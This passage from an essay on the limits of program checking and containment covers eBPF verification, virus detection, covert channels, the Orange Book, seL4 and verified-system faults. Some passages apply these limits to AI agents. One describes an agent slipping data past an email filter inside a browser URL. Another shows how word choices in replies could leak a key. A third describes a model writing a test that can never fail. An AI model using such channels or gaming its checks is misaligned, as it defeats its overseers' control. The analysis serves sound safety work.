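    otherwise: stop
```

If the checker answers well before the limit, either answer is wrong. A checker that is always correct must run for a number of steps roughly proportional to T, so that Contrary has no time left to act. Raising the limit to a trillion steps adds only about 40 bits to Contrary's code.

Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers, each against the program written to defeat it, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The seven faster ones were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's code for the forbidden operation.

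Ordinary programs were much easier to check. His 2.2 million random programs had between 4 and 24 instructions. Watching the first 8 steps caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, the share missed fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. Only two unsafe programs of any length passed a 64-step test.

At every test length from 64 steps upwards, the test for the secrecy rule wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases he examined, the program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other.

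The random programs were easy to check because nothing made them delay the forbidden action. At every program length, half of the unsafe ones had performed it by the sixth step. Contrary waits for the checker's verdict and then does the opposite, and anyone with the checker's code can generate such a program mechanically. Pérez-Acle drew his random programs uniformly from possible instruction sequences, and he warns that another mix would give different error rates and that the simulations don't show how common adversarial programs are.

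Contrary is less of a threat to the eBPF verifier than these results might suggest. A sound checker can reject it, and then the forbidden action never happens and the only loss is one harmless program. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four sound checkers. No checker approved the program built against it, and none of these programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps. To get an unsafe program into the kernel, an attacker would have to find a mistake in the verifier.

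### Computation budgets and supplied proofs

Other systems get around the impossibility proofs by giving up something else. Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs, limits how much computation each transaction can use, measured in units called gas. With proof-carrying code, the author of a program supplies a proof that it is safe, and the computer that receives it only has to check the proof.

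| Mechanism | Assumption it relaxes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | The checker must approve every safe program | Developers have to rewrite some safe programs |
| Ethereum's gas | Programs can run for an unlimited time | Long calculations may run out of gas before they finish |
| Proof-carrying code | The checker must judge a program without help, and approve every safe one | Somebody has to find the proofs, and the checker refuses safe programs without one |
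| Runtime monitor | The verdict must come before the program runs | The monitor may stop a program halfway through its work |

Researchers have combined the first and third of these methods by adding proof-carrying code to eBPF. When the verifier can't show that an instruction is safe, it records the exact condition under which the instruction would be unsafe. Software outside the kernel then searches for a proof that this condition can never occur, and a small checker inside the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Cai and colleagues report that this approach has let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

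### Mistakes in the checker

If the proof checker works correctly, the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote a proof, because a false proof will fail the check. But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker of one such add-on, which has about 5,000 lines of code. The checker accepted some proof steps without examining them and applied some incorrect rules of arithmetic. The researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted.

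They then wrote a replacement, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. It rejected the forgeries. In a test on 1,891 proofs, it accepted every proof that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old checker had wrongly rejected. Overall, it was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Keel's trusted base still includes the C compiler, a description of how the kernel's functions behave, and the standard eBPF verifier, which generates the condition that each proof has to refute.

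The standard verifier has had bugs. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes that researchers had found errors in the part that calculates ranges of values. It presents a multiplication routine with a machine-checked proof, and Linux adopted the routine in version 6.18. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites a warning from a test version of Linux 6.19, in which the verifier's sanity check reported a violation of its range bounds. Such a warning shows that the range calculations still go wrong, though it doesn't by itself mean that an unsafe program could get through.

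Proving the whole verifier correct would be much harder than proving one routine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reported that nobody had comprehensively studied whether the verifier's guarantees were sound, and that the code changed a lot with every kernel release. *SafeBPF* (2024) added that the verifier had no formal specification and had more than doubled in size in four years. The design is meant to be sound, but nobody has proved that the code is, which makes this a clear case of the build gap. SafeBPF proposes hardware-assisted protection while programs run, in case the verifier approves something it shouldn't.

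### AI agents that call tools

The eBPF approach works because the programs are small, the specification is precise, and developers are willing to rewrite code that the verifier rejects. AI agents that write general-purpose programs meet at most the last condition, since an agent can rewrite rejected code as often as necessary. Nobody has a precise specification of harmless behaviour for them. A more promising approach is to check an agent's tool calls, which are its requests to send an email, query a database or use another outside service.

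*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes a way to make this kind of check complete. It distinguishes between what a system can do and what its rules cover. In McCann's example, an agent has email, a database and a web browser, and a filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent can get around the filter by putting the information into a web address and opening it in the browser. McCann proposes letting programs calculate freely but act only by submitting requests, each of which a gate approves or denies.

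This is a sensible design, but McCann overstates the argument for it. He claims that because of Rice's theorem, no runtime monitor can determine whether an arbitrary program's next action will break the rules. But Schneider's monitors only have to recognise a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Part of the disagreement is about words, because McCann says that a monitor that can block actions is really "a governance boundary". His own gate is therefore a monitor in Schneider's sense, and Schneider's limits apply to it. Pérez-Acle cites a 2026 preprint by S. Ray with a similar result, that gates on tool calls can enforce only safety properties.

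The gate doesn't solve McCann's own example either. The request to open the web address passes through the gate, but the gate has to detect that the address contains sensitive information, perhaps in disguise. McCann's argument that the gate makes a simple decision about structured data holds for deciding whether an agent may use the browser, but not for deciding whether an address contains sensitive information. A designer could ban all web requests after a database query, much like Schneider's rule about files and messages. The gate could enforce this ban perfectly, but the agent could no longer look up a customer's order and then check the delivery company's website.

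In a companion preprint, *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), McCann concedes that it is "trivially true" that a gate can decide decidable rules about finite data. The difficulty is making sure nothing can bypass the gate. He proves that nothing can in his model by going through its rules. Only one rule carries out an action, and it requires approval. A computer has verified this proof and hundreds of others, but they apply only to the model, which may leave out an open network port on the machine that runs the agent.

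McCann, who works at the company Mashin, measured how much time the gate added on his own system. In 50 runs, the median time was 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it, a difference too small to matter. Rebuilding existing software would be a far greater burden. McCann acknowledges that most agent frameworks would need a new architecture because they mix calculation with direct access to outside services. He also acknowledges that a policy can be bad even if it is perfectly enforced.

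He also describes an agent that handles about 200 refund requests a day for a financial company. A gate could enforce a maximum refund exactly, and a daily maximum if it kept a running total. It couldn't determine from the request whether the customer's complaint was true. McCann's gate can pass such a case to a person, but somebody has to decide which cases to pass on, and the company has to pay someone to review them.

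## Computer viruses and covert channels

McCann's gate may fail to detect sensitive information in a request, and information may also leave by a route the gate doesn't cover. Computer security researchers encountered both problems decades before AI agents existed. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus. Butler Lampson had pointed out in 1973 that a program can leak information through channels that weren't designed for communication.

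### A virus that contradicts its detector

Cohen calls a program a virus if it changes other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposes that somebody has written a detector, D, that always decides correctly whether a program is a virus. An attacker could then write this program:

```
ContradictoryVirus:
    if D(ContradictoryVirus) answers "not a virus":
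        infect another program
    otherwise: do nothing
```

As with the halting problem, either answer is wrong, so D can't exist. In the journal version, *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) adds experiments and concludes that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

Watching what programs do doesn't reliably identify viruses either. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, though programmers have good reasons to do this. A runtime monitor could catch every attempt to change a program file, but it would also have to distinguish changes the user wanted from those the user didn't.

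Cohen's proof gives each detector its own virus, so it leaves open whether every virus has some detector that can catch it. Cohen thought so, writing that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected". Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that he was wrong about viruses that change as they spread. Their example contains a replaceable subroutine:

```
V:
    if subroutine(V) answers "virus": stop
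    otherwise: replace subroutine with random code
               and infect another program
```

The random code could be anything, so for any detector, some possible version of V contains that detector's code. That version runs the detector on itself and then does the opposite of what the result indicates. Every detector is therefore wrong about some version of V. No detector can catch every version of V and never flag a clean program, even if it is allowed to give either result for programs infected with other viruses.

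Chess and White consider the practical impact small. A scanner could flag every program with V's structure. It would sometimes flag a version that stops without infecting anything, but nobody needs such a program.

### How antivirus software copes

Cohen had already suggested accepting both false alarms and missed viruses to catch many viruses. In the terms used earlier, an antivirus scanner is usually neither sound nor complete. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) likewise concludes from the theory that people have to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

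The simplest way to detect a virus is to search files for a pattern from a known one. Cohen gives the example of a virus whose first line is always 1234567, and a replacement for the "run" command that refuses any program starting with that line. An attacker who knows about this check can change the line to 123456. Antivirus companies therefore have to keep collecting new viruses and sending out new patterns, which may come too late to protect the first victims of a new virus. Scanners also look for suspicious behaviour, but Cohen warned that an attacker who knows the threshold for an alarm can stay below it.

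Operating systems have since come to rely less on detection. On a modern phone, each app normally runs in its own sandbox and can't modify other apps. Even a virus that no scanner recognises therefore can't infect other apps, in Cohen's sense, unless it exploits a flaw in the sandbox. This protection limits sharing, as Cohen expected. He thought prevention might be infeasible wherever people wanted widespread sharing, and apps on a phone share much less than programs on a 1980s computer did.

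### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. A miscalculation leaves wrong results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson wants to be able to confine any program, even a malicious one, although some programs will no longer work when confined.

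Some leaks are obvious, such as saving the data in a file that the owner can read. But the program can also encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. Or it can use a file lock, which stops one program from opening a file while another is using it. The program opens a file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files act as clocks that signal when the next bit is ready.

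The program can even signal by varying its load on the machine, which changes how fast other programs run. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning one "not intended for information transfer at all". Security engineers now use the term for the file lock as well, and distinguish covert storage channels from covert timing channels.

Lampson argues that a program can be confined. It must keep no memory between uses. Forbidding it to call any other program would be enough, but this is impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. Lampson therefore allows calls to programs that the customer trusts or that are themselves confined. The program could also leak information through the bill or the load on the machine, so the customer must determine in advance what goes into these channels. The operating system then has to make the program comply, for instance by slowing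 it down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

Closing every covert channel requires finding them all, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to do this in a system of even moderate complexity. He listed the kinds he could think of. Closing the known channels also wastes much of the machine's capacity, because the program has to look equally busy whatever data it handles. Lampson's less wasteful alternative is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

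Adding noise limits a channel without closing it. If each bit arrives wrong with probability p, the most information that each transmitted bit can carry is

1 + p log<sub>2</sub> p + (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

A covert channel that gets a quarter of its bits wrong still carries about 0.19 bits of information per bit sent. The capacity reaches zero only when half the bits are wrong, because the received bits are then no more informative than coin tosses. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) gives the example of a channel that sends one bit every thousand seconds, with a quarter of them wrong. A spy can use it to send the answer to a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence in about five hours, by repeating the answer.

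Proctor and Neumann reject the view that covert channels are inevitable. Many exist because a computer divides its resources according to demand, so one program can notice how much another is using. Giving each program a fixed share removes this signal but wastes any share left unused. For processors, they recommend separate machines for separate levels of secrecy, linked by specially designed disks and network equipment. They concede that a general-purpose processor shared between levels seems either impractical or insecure.

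### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense (1985) needed computers that could hold classified information while serving people with different security clearances. Its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, sort systems into classes from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a verified design. From class B1 upwards, a program working at the secret level can't write to a file at a lower level. A malicious program might still signal through a covert channel to another program controlled by an uncleared user.

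The book's chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds for a channel's bandwidth, the rate at which it can carry information:

- Above 100 bits per second, the bandwidth is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked as fast as a common device printed its output.
- Below 1 bit per second, the channel is acceptable in most settings.
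- If the bandwidth may exceed 0.1 bits per second, the system should, where possible, be able to record the channel's use.

These figures are a compromise with speed, because narrowing a channel often slows the system down for legitimate users.

The protection these thresholds give depends on the size of the secret. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes, while a one-terabyte file (8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits) would take about 250,000 years. Even at 0.1 bits per second, where the guideline no longer recommends keeping a record, the key leaks in about 43 minutes. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately, so a spy who can use ten acceptable channels at once could get almost 10 bits per second.

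Proctor and Neumann object that most security officers care whether a secret gets out, not just how quickly. They accept slow leaks in special cases, such as military information that stops being secret before it could leak. Otherwise they see tolerating covert channels as an excuse for building systems with unnecessary flaws.

From class B2, the Orange Book required developers to search for covert channels, measure or estimate the bandwidth of each one, and explain the trade-offs they had made in restricting them, so the remaining risk was at least documented. Gligor (1993) later wrote a technical guide to this work for the National Computer Security Center, the government body that evaluated products. Even if a product had a good rating, an official at the agency using it still had to approve each system for its actual use before it could hold classified data.

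### Enforcement through purchasing

No law obliged computer companies to meet the criteria. The Department of Defense required its own organisations to use them when evaluating systems for classified information, and intended them for use in purchasing specifications. A company that wanted this business could submit its product to the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* notes that standards become important very quickly when the government that writes them is also one of the largest customers.

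The evaluators had power over the participating companies. Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that IBM's security product RACF received only a C1 rating, although an early draft had named it as a candidate for class C2. People at the time attributed this to RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. Companies and evaluators argued about the meaning of the criteria in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. A 1988 entry defines "security relevant" as anything that the evaluators feel may be relevant to security.

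Under the criteria, companies were expected to start at C2 and work their way up, but few did. The table uses Lipner's figures for completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, which count some products more than once because companies had several versions evaluated.

| Class | Required work on covert channels | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | None | 33 |
| B1 | None | 28 |
| B2 | Search for storage channels and estimate their bandwidth | 6 |
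| B3 | Do the same for timing channels | 5 |
| A1 | Use formal methods in the search as well | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in classes with any requirements for covert channels, and only four were in the top class.

Lipner blames weak demand. In 1990, Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major company because it thought the market was too small. Lipner worked for Digital when the criteria came out and also reviewed them, so he knew both sides but wasn't neutral. The controls were also hard to use. A naval experiment with secure email found a system based on the standard security model almost unusable. Designers could add exceptions for trusted programs, but these weakened the model's guarantees.

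A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This worked much better. Most companies had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level, so government customers could hardly buy one that hadn't been. Features such as individual logins and access permissions are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. The purchasing requirement enforced features that companies could add to their ordinary products, but it couldn't create a market for a separate, much more secure product that few customers wanted.

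The American scheme was open only to American companies, so other countries set up their own, and companies that sold both in America and abroad had to pay for two evaluations. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999. According to *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective for the book's 30th anniversary, the Orange Book's fixed packages of features and assurance were well thought out but didn't suit every kind of product. Rothke's *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?* reports that security specialists held a mock wake for the Orange Book at a conference in December 2000.

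The new scheme had some of the same problems as the old one. In the late 1990s, people looking for vulnerabilities in commercial products found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The American branch of the Common Criteria announced in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because it diverted effort into features and paperwork that customers didn't value.

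### What carries over to AI systems

Lampson's rules apply to AI agents almost unchanged. An agent that keeps notes between tasks has a memory, so it could collect data from one customer and reveal it to another. An agent that calls a web service breaks his rule about calls unless the operator trusts or confines that service.

His remedy for the bill works less well for an AI system's answers. A customer can calculate a bill in advance from the seller's published prices, but a customer who could calculate an answer in advance would not need to ask for it. Suppose a reply contains 100 places where either of two words would do. Those choices can encode 100 bits, so three such replies are enough to carry a 256-bit key. A second program could reword each reply, but it would then be part of the trusted base.

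Bandwidth limits still help protect large files. A model with a trillion parameters is a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so even a limit far above 1 bit per second would make it very slow to steal. The same limit would do little to protect a password. Separate hardware closes more channels, but Proctor and Neumann warn that complicated procedures for coordinating separate machines by hand can lead to frequent accidental leaks.

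The Orange Book's covert channel rules concern secrecy, which is only part of containment. An agent with permission to delete a company's files can do so without a hidden channel, and limiting bandwidth would not reduce the damage.

The antivirus approach works for AI containment only where failures are survivable. Companies can update their scanners after the first infections because most infections do limited damage and later users benefit from the update. If a single AI escape could do irreversible harm, there might be no chance to update the safeguards.

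Some defences against viruses also assumed that the attacker's software was unsophisticated. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, had described a compiler that recognises the login program and secretly adds a back door. Cohen suggested rewriting the login program so thoroughly that the "best AI program of the day" couldn't recognise it in the time available. That was a modest standard in 1984, and this kind of defence gets weaker as AI systems get better at reading code.

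Purchasing power gives governments less control over AI than the Orange Book's history might suggest. They can refuse to buy an AI system that nobody has evaluated, but this gives them no leverage over a model that the developer uses only in-house.

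## Verified software

The Orange Book's top class, A1, required a verified design but no proof about the code implementing it. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, a working operating-system kernel. Since then, people have extended the proof, built on the kernel and attacked it, so we can ask how useful a finished proof is in practice.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does as little as possible and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It manages memory, passes messages between programs, and lets each program do only what it holds a permission for. Even device drivers, the programs that operate disks and network cards, run outside the kernel.

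### What the seL4 team proved

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as its specification describes. The specification gives the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel produces it. When both are written in the same notation, the specification is about a third as long as the C code.

The proof compares the C code with the specification step by step. Suppose the code can go from state s to state s′, and s corresponds to state σ in the specification. The researchers had to show that the specification also allows a step from σ to some state σ′ that corresponds to s′. If this holds for every possible step, the code can never do anything that the specification doesn't allow. They did this in two stages, with a more detailed specification between the original one and the code.

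As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or enters an endless loop, and no malformed request can subvert it. The team could prove this despite the halting problem because they had to prove termination for only one program and could rearrange its code when a proof got too difficult.

The proof also holds whatever programs run on top of the kernel. Klein and colleagues modelled these programs as able to make any change to the memory they can access, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues later showed that no procedure can predict for every program whether it will do harm, but the seL4 proof didn't require such predictions because it is about the boundary around the programs. The proof doesn't show that the permissions are sensible. If a designer gives an AI agent permission to use the network, a correct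 kernel will let the agent use it.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of the C as verified. The proof took 200,000 lines, about 27 for each verified line of C, and would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Most of the work went into the proof rather than the kernel:

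| Task | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Designing and testing a prototype | about 2 person-years |
| Writing the C code | about 2 person-months |
| Building proof tools and libraries | about 9 person-years |
| Proving seL4 itself correct | 11 person-years |

Some of the benefit came from attempting the proof. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. None of those 144 involved a flawed algorithm, because the team had already found such errors in the first stage of the proof. That stage led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs.

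Klein and colleagues estimated that building a similar kernel again would take 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof, or about twice the effort of a conventional kernel with no assurance. They compared this with certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, the Orange Book's successor, which would cost $87 million for seL4 by the industry's rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code. A new team would probably be slower, because Klein and colleagues had just spent years building the tools.

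The developers also made the proof easier by limiting the kernel. The verified version ran on a single processor, mostly with interrupts off, and let other programs decide how to allocate memory. The kernel was still fast. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-tuned assembly code, although the fast route for messages wasn't yet part of the verified code.

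In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later verified this fast route. They also proved that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access permissions. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the proofs have since expanded to cover system start-up components outside the kernel and more types of processor.

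### What the proof leaves out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* publishes the current assumptions, which are that:

- the remaining assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it
- the kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly
- about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state
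- the team found every condition the kernel must meet to use its own memory safely
- devices that can write directly to memory are absent or don't misbehave
- for the proof of secrecy only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow.

The seL4 team says that "assumptions are not limitations or problems", because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. This is an advantage only if somebody does the reviewing. For example, a network card may write incoming data straight into memory. If its driver tells it to write to the wrong place, it can overwrite the kernel, and the proof no longer applies. The team therefore warns that drivers for such devices must be verified too. If a company installs an unverified one, it loses the guarantee even though the kernel itself is verified.

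The team knows that the last assumption is false. The secrecy proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not covert timing channels. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of flaws in most modern processors that made this omission much more serious. A processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and carrying them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A hostile program can work out secrets from those traces by measuring how long memory accesses take.

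Spectre didn't refute any theorem about seL4, because the hardware model used in the proofs leaves out speculative execution and timing. But Spectre could still leak a user's password. The flaw lies in the gap between that model and real hardware, which more proofs about the C code could not have closed.

HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, put the seL4 kernel on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. During a flight in 2017, hostile software that the testers had planted on board took over some subsystems but couldn't disrupt the flight. This is good evidence for containment because the hostile software started inside the aircraft's computers. However, the trial covered only particular attacks, so it can't show that no attack could have escaped.

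### Sixteen faults in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 faults that machine-checked proofs had missed in three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers, which have to agree even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The protocols for this are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found the faults by reading the systems' code and testing them with damaged, repeated and missing messages.

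| Location | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to networks and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved any program if the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Of the 11 faults in the connecting code, three involved files and three involved limits on resources such as memory. The other five came from wrong assumptions about the network or the messages sent over it. Chapar's servers, for instance, exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. In Verdi, a client could insert a second command by putting a line break into a request.

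The tool faults are more worrying, because they could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output. If a second message reported that the prover had crashed, the tool missed it and marked the program as verified, even if the program contained a plainly false claim. This could easily happen, because IronFleet's own distribution included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. In another case, if a user interrupted the verifier halfway through, it would report that it had found no errors.

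IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines of code to stop the system from discarding duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. If a bank relied on such a program, a customer whose computer resent a payment might pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution. A prover couldn't have settled the disagreement, because it was about what the system was supposed to do.

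The empty last row of the table is just as important. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers looked specifically for protocol errors and found none, although well-established unverified systems had many. They caution that three research prototypes and 16 faults are a small sample.

### Testing ordinary and verified compilers

The original seL4 proof assumed that GCC, a widely used compiler, correctly translated the kernel's C code into machine instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how safe this assumption is. Their program, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a number summarising their calculations. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

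The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined, such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store, and 52 more where the standard allows more than one result. Csmith had to avoid these or make sure they didn't affect the output.

Over three years, the researchers used Csmith to find and report 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. Csmith found both kinds of error in each commercial compiler within a few hours.

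They also describe how Google engineers lost a safety check in a sandbox even though the compiler had no bug. A routine rewrite made the check depend on an undefined operation, so the compiler was allowed to generate any code for it. The compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing, although the source code still appeared to contain the check.

CompCert is a compiler whose main translation steps have a machine-checked proof. Csmith found six faults in the unverified part that first reads the C code. It found two more that arose because the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, although another program caught the resulting errors. CompCert's developer then extended the proof to cover more of the unverified part. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its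 development version was the only compiler they tested for which they could no longer find a mistranslated program.

This evidence is stronger because Csmith was designed mainly to find bugs in the middle stages of a compiler, which optimize the code. At least 49 of the 79 bugs it found in GCC were in those stages. It found none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covers. If the proof had only moved bugs to places nobody was checking, this test would probably have found some.

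### A proof that missed the attack

In 2017 a flaw called KRACK showed how a system can have correct proofs and still be insecure. Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, described an attack on WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. The third message makes the phone install the key and set its packet counter to zero. For each packet, the phone uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, K, and combines it with the message, P, to get the encrypted text, C = P ⊕ K. (The symbol ⊕ means that two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1.)

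An attacker can block the phone's reply to the third message. The router then assumes that the message got lost and sends it again, and the phone reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. Two different packets now use the same stream, so anyone who records them can cancel it out:

C<sub>1</sub> ⊕ C<sub>2</sub> = (P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ K) ⊕ (P<sub>2</sub> ⊕ K) = P<sub>1</sub> ⊕ P<sub>2</sub>

If the attacker can guess one message, this gives the other.

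*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains why the existing proofs didn't prevent this. In 2005, researchers had proved that the four messages produce a secret key even if an attacker tampers with them. Others had proved that the encryption is secure as long as the same counter value is never used twice with the same key. Both results are still true, but apparently nobody had checked that the four-message exchange always met the condition that the encryption depended on.

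*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* tested formal models of vulnerable devices against every security property that the 802.11 standard required of the handshake. The models violated none of them, so the paper proposes an additional property that the attack does violate. A manufacturer could have proved that a phone satisfied every required property even though the phone was vulnerable.

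Green blames the IEEE, which publishes the standard, for working in private and making its documents hard to obtain. The standard also had no formal description of the exchange, so programmers had to work from scattered fragments of pseudocode. The repeated message caused phones running Android 6 to install an all-zero key.

Green thinks nobody examined the combination because it was too complex to analyse by hand. A reader who verifies software replied that combining the proofs wouldn't have been hard, and that somebody would have done it if the standards committee had required a proof before approving the protocol. The Wi-Fi standard runs to more than three thousand pages, which supports Green. But *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later showed that such an analysis was possible, at least once people knew what to look for. It modelled the key exchange and the encryption together,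 in enough detail to detect the attack, and proved that certain countermeasures work.

### Where the remaining faults gather

In these cases the proofs removed the faults they covered. The remaining faults were in the specifications, at the interfaces between proved and unproved parts, and in the trusted base. This is partly true by definition, since a correct proof leaves nowhere else for a fault to be. But the proofs could have been wrong, and the remaining faults could have been spread across much more code. Fonseca and colleagues traced the faults they found to interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines, and not to the far larger operating systems and provers underneath, although they looked less closely at those.

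This makes the remaining faults easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the interfaces, specifications and tools, and it detected 13 of the 16 faults automatically. One of their methods is to damage a verified program on purpose and run the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. For one function in IronFleet, random changes revealed the missing rule about duplicates after 18 attempts on average, while another function took about 8,000.

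Cryptographers were arguing about the value of such proofs long before KRACK. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected that the phrase "provable security" implies much more than the theorems establish. One of their examples was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. Its designers published it with a security proof in 1994, and it became widely accepted, but in 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof. Other researchers then repaired the proof for RSA, the encryption system most often used with OAEP.

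Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their criticism rested on philosophical mistakes and a misunderstanding of the research. Green calls the 2005 Wi-Fi proof good and important work, and he wants machines to check such proofs, preferably against the code people actually run.

The two sides are partly talking about different failures. A proof checker would very probably have caught the gap in the OAEP proof, because it is good at checking each step. Checking the 2005 proof wouldn't have caught KRACK, because that proof had no gap. Koblitz and Menezes were right that people read too much into the word "proved", but that is a reason to read the theorem carefully, and it's hard to see how having fewer proofs would have made Wi-Fi safer.

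### The cost of proof and AI assistance

Most software has no such proof, mainly because producing one takes so much work. At the seL4 team's optimistic rate of 6 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying a million lines would take 800 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size. Effort probably grows faster than that, because a rule about one data structure can require a proof that no other part of the kernel breaks it.

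AI systems that write proofs could reduce this cost even if they are unreliable. GPT-5's poor justifications in the termination tests would be a problem for a developer who accepted them unchecked, but a developer with a proof checker can reject each bad attempt and ask for another, paying only for the computing time.

Verified software would still take substantial human work even if AI wrote the proofs. Of the roughly 25 person-years that Trustworthy Systems counts for the whole seL4 project, 11 went into the proof specific to the kernel. An AI system that produced this proof without human effort would have saved less than half the total. Later projects can also reuse many of the tools, but somebody would still have to decide what the kernel should do, write the start-up code and check the hardware.

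Developers will also be tempted to let the AI system write the specification. This is riskier than letting it write the proof, because a proof checker can't detect that a specification is too weak. One of the faults in Chapar was in a test of a photo-sharing program. The test should have checked whether a photo had arrived, but it checked for the accompanying post instead, in a branch that ran only if the post was there, so it could never fail. A person wrote that test by accident, but an AI system under pressure to produce a program that passes could easily write one like it.

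## Passenger aircraft: a safety target too strict to test

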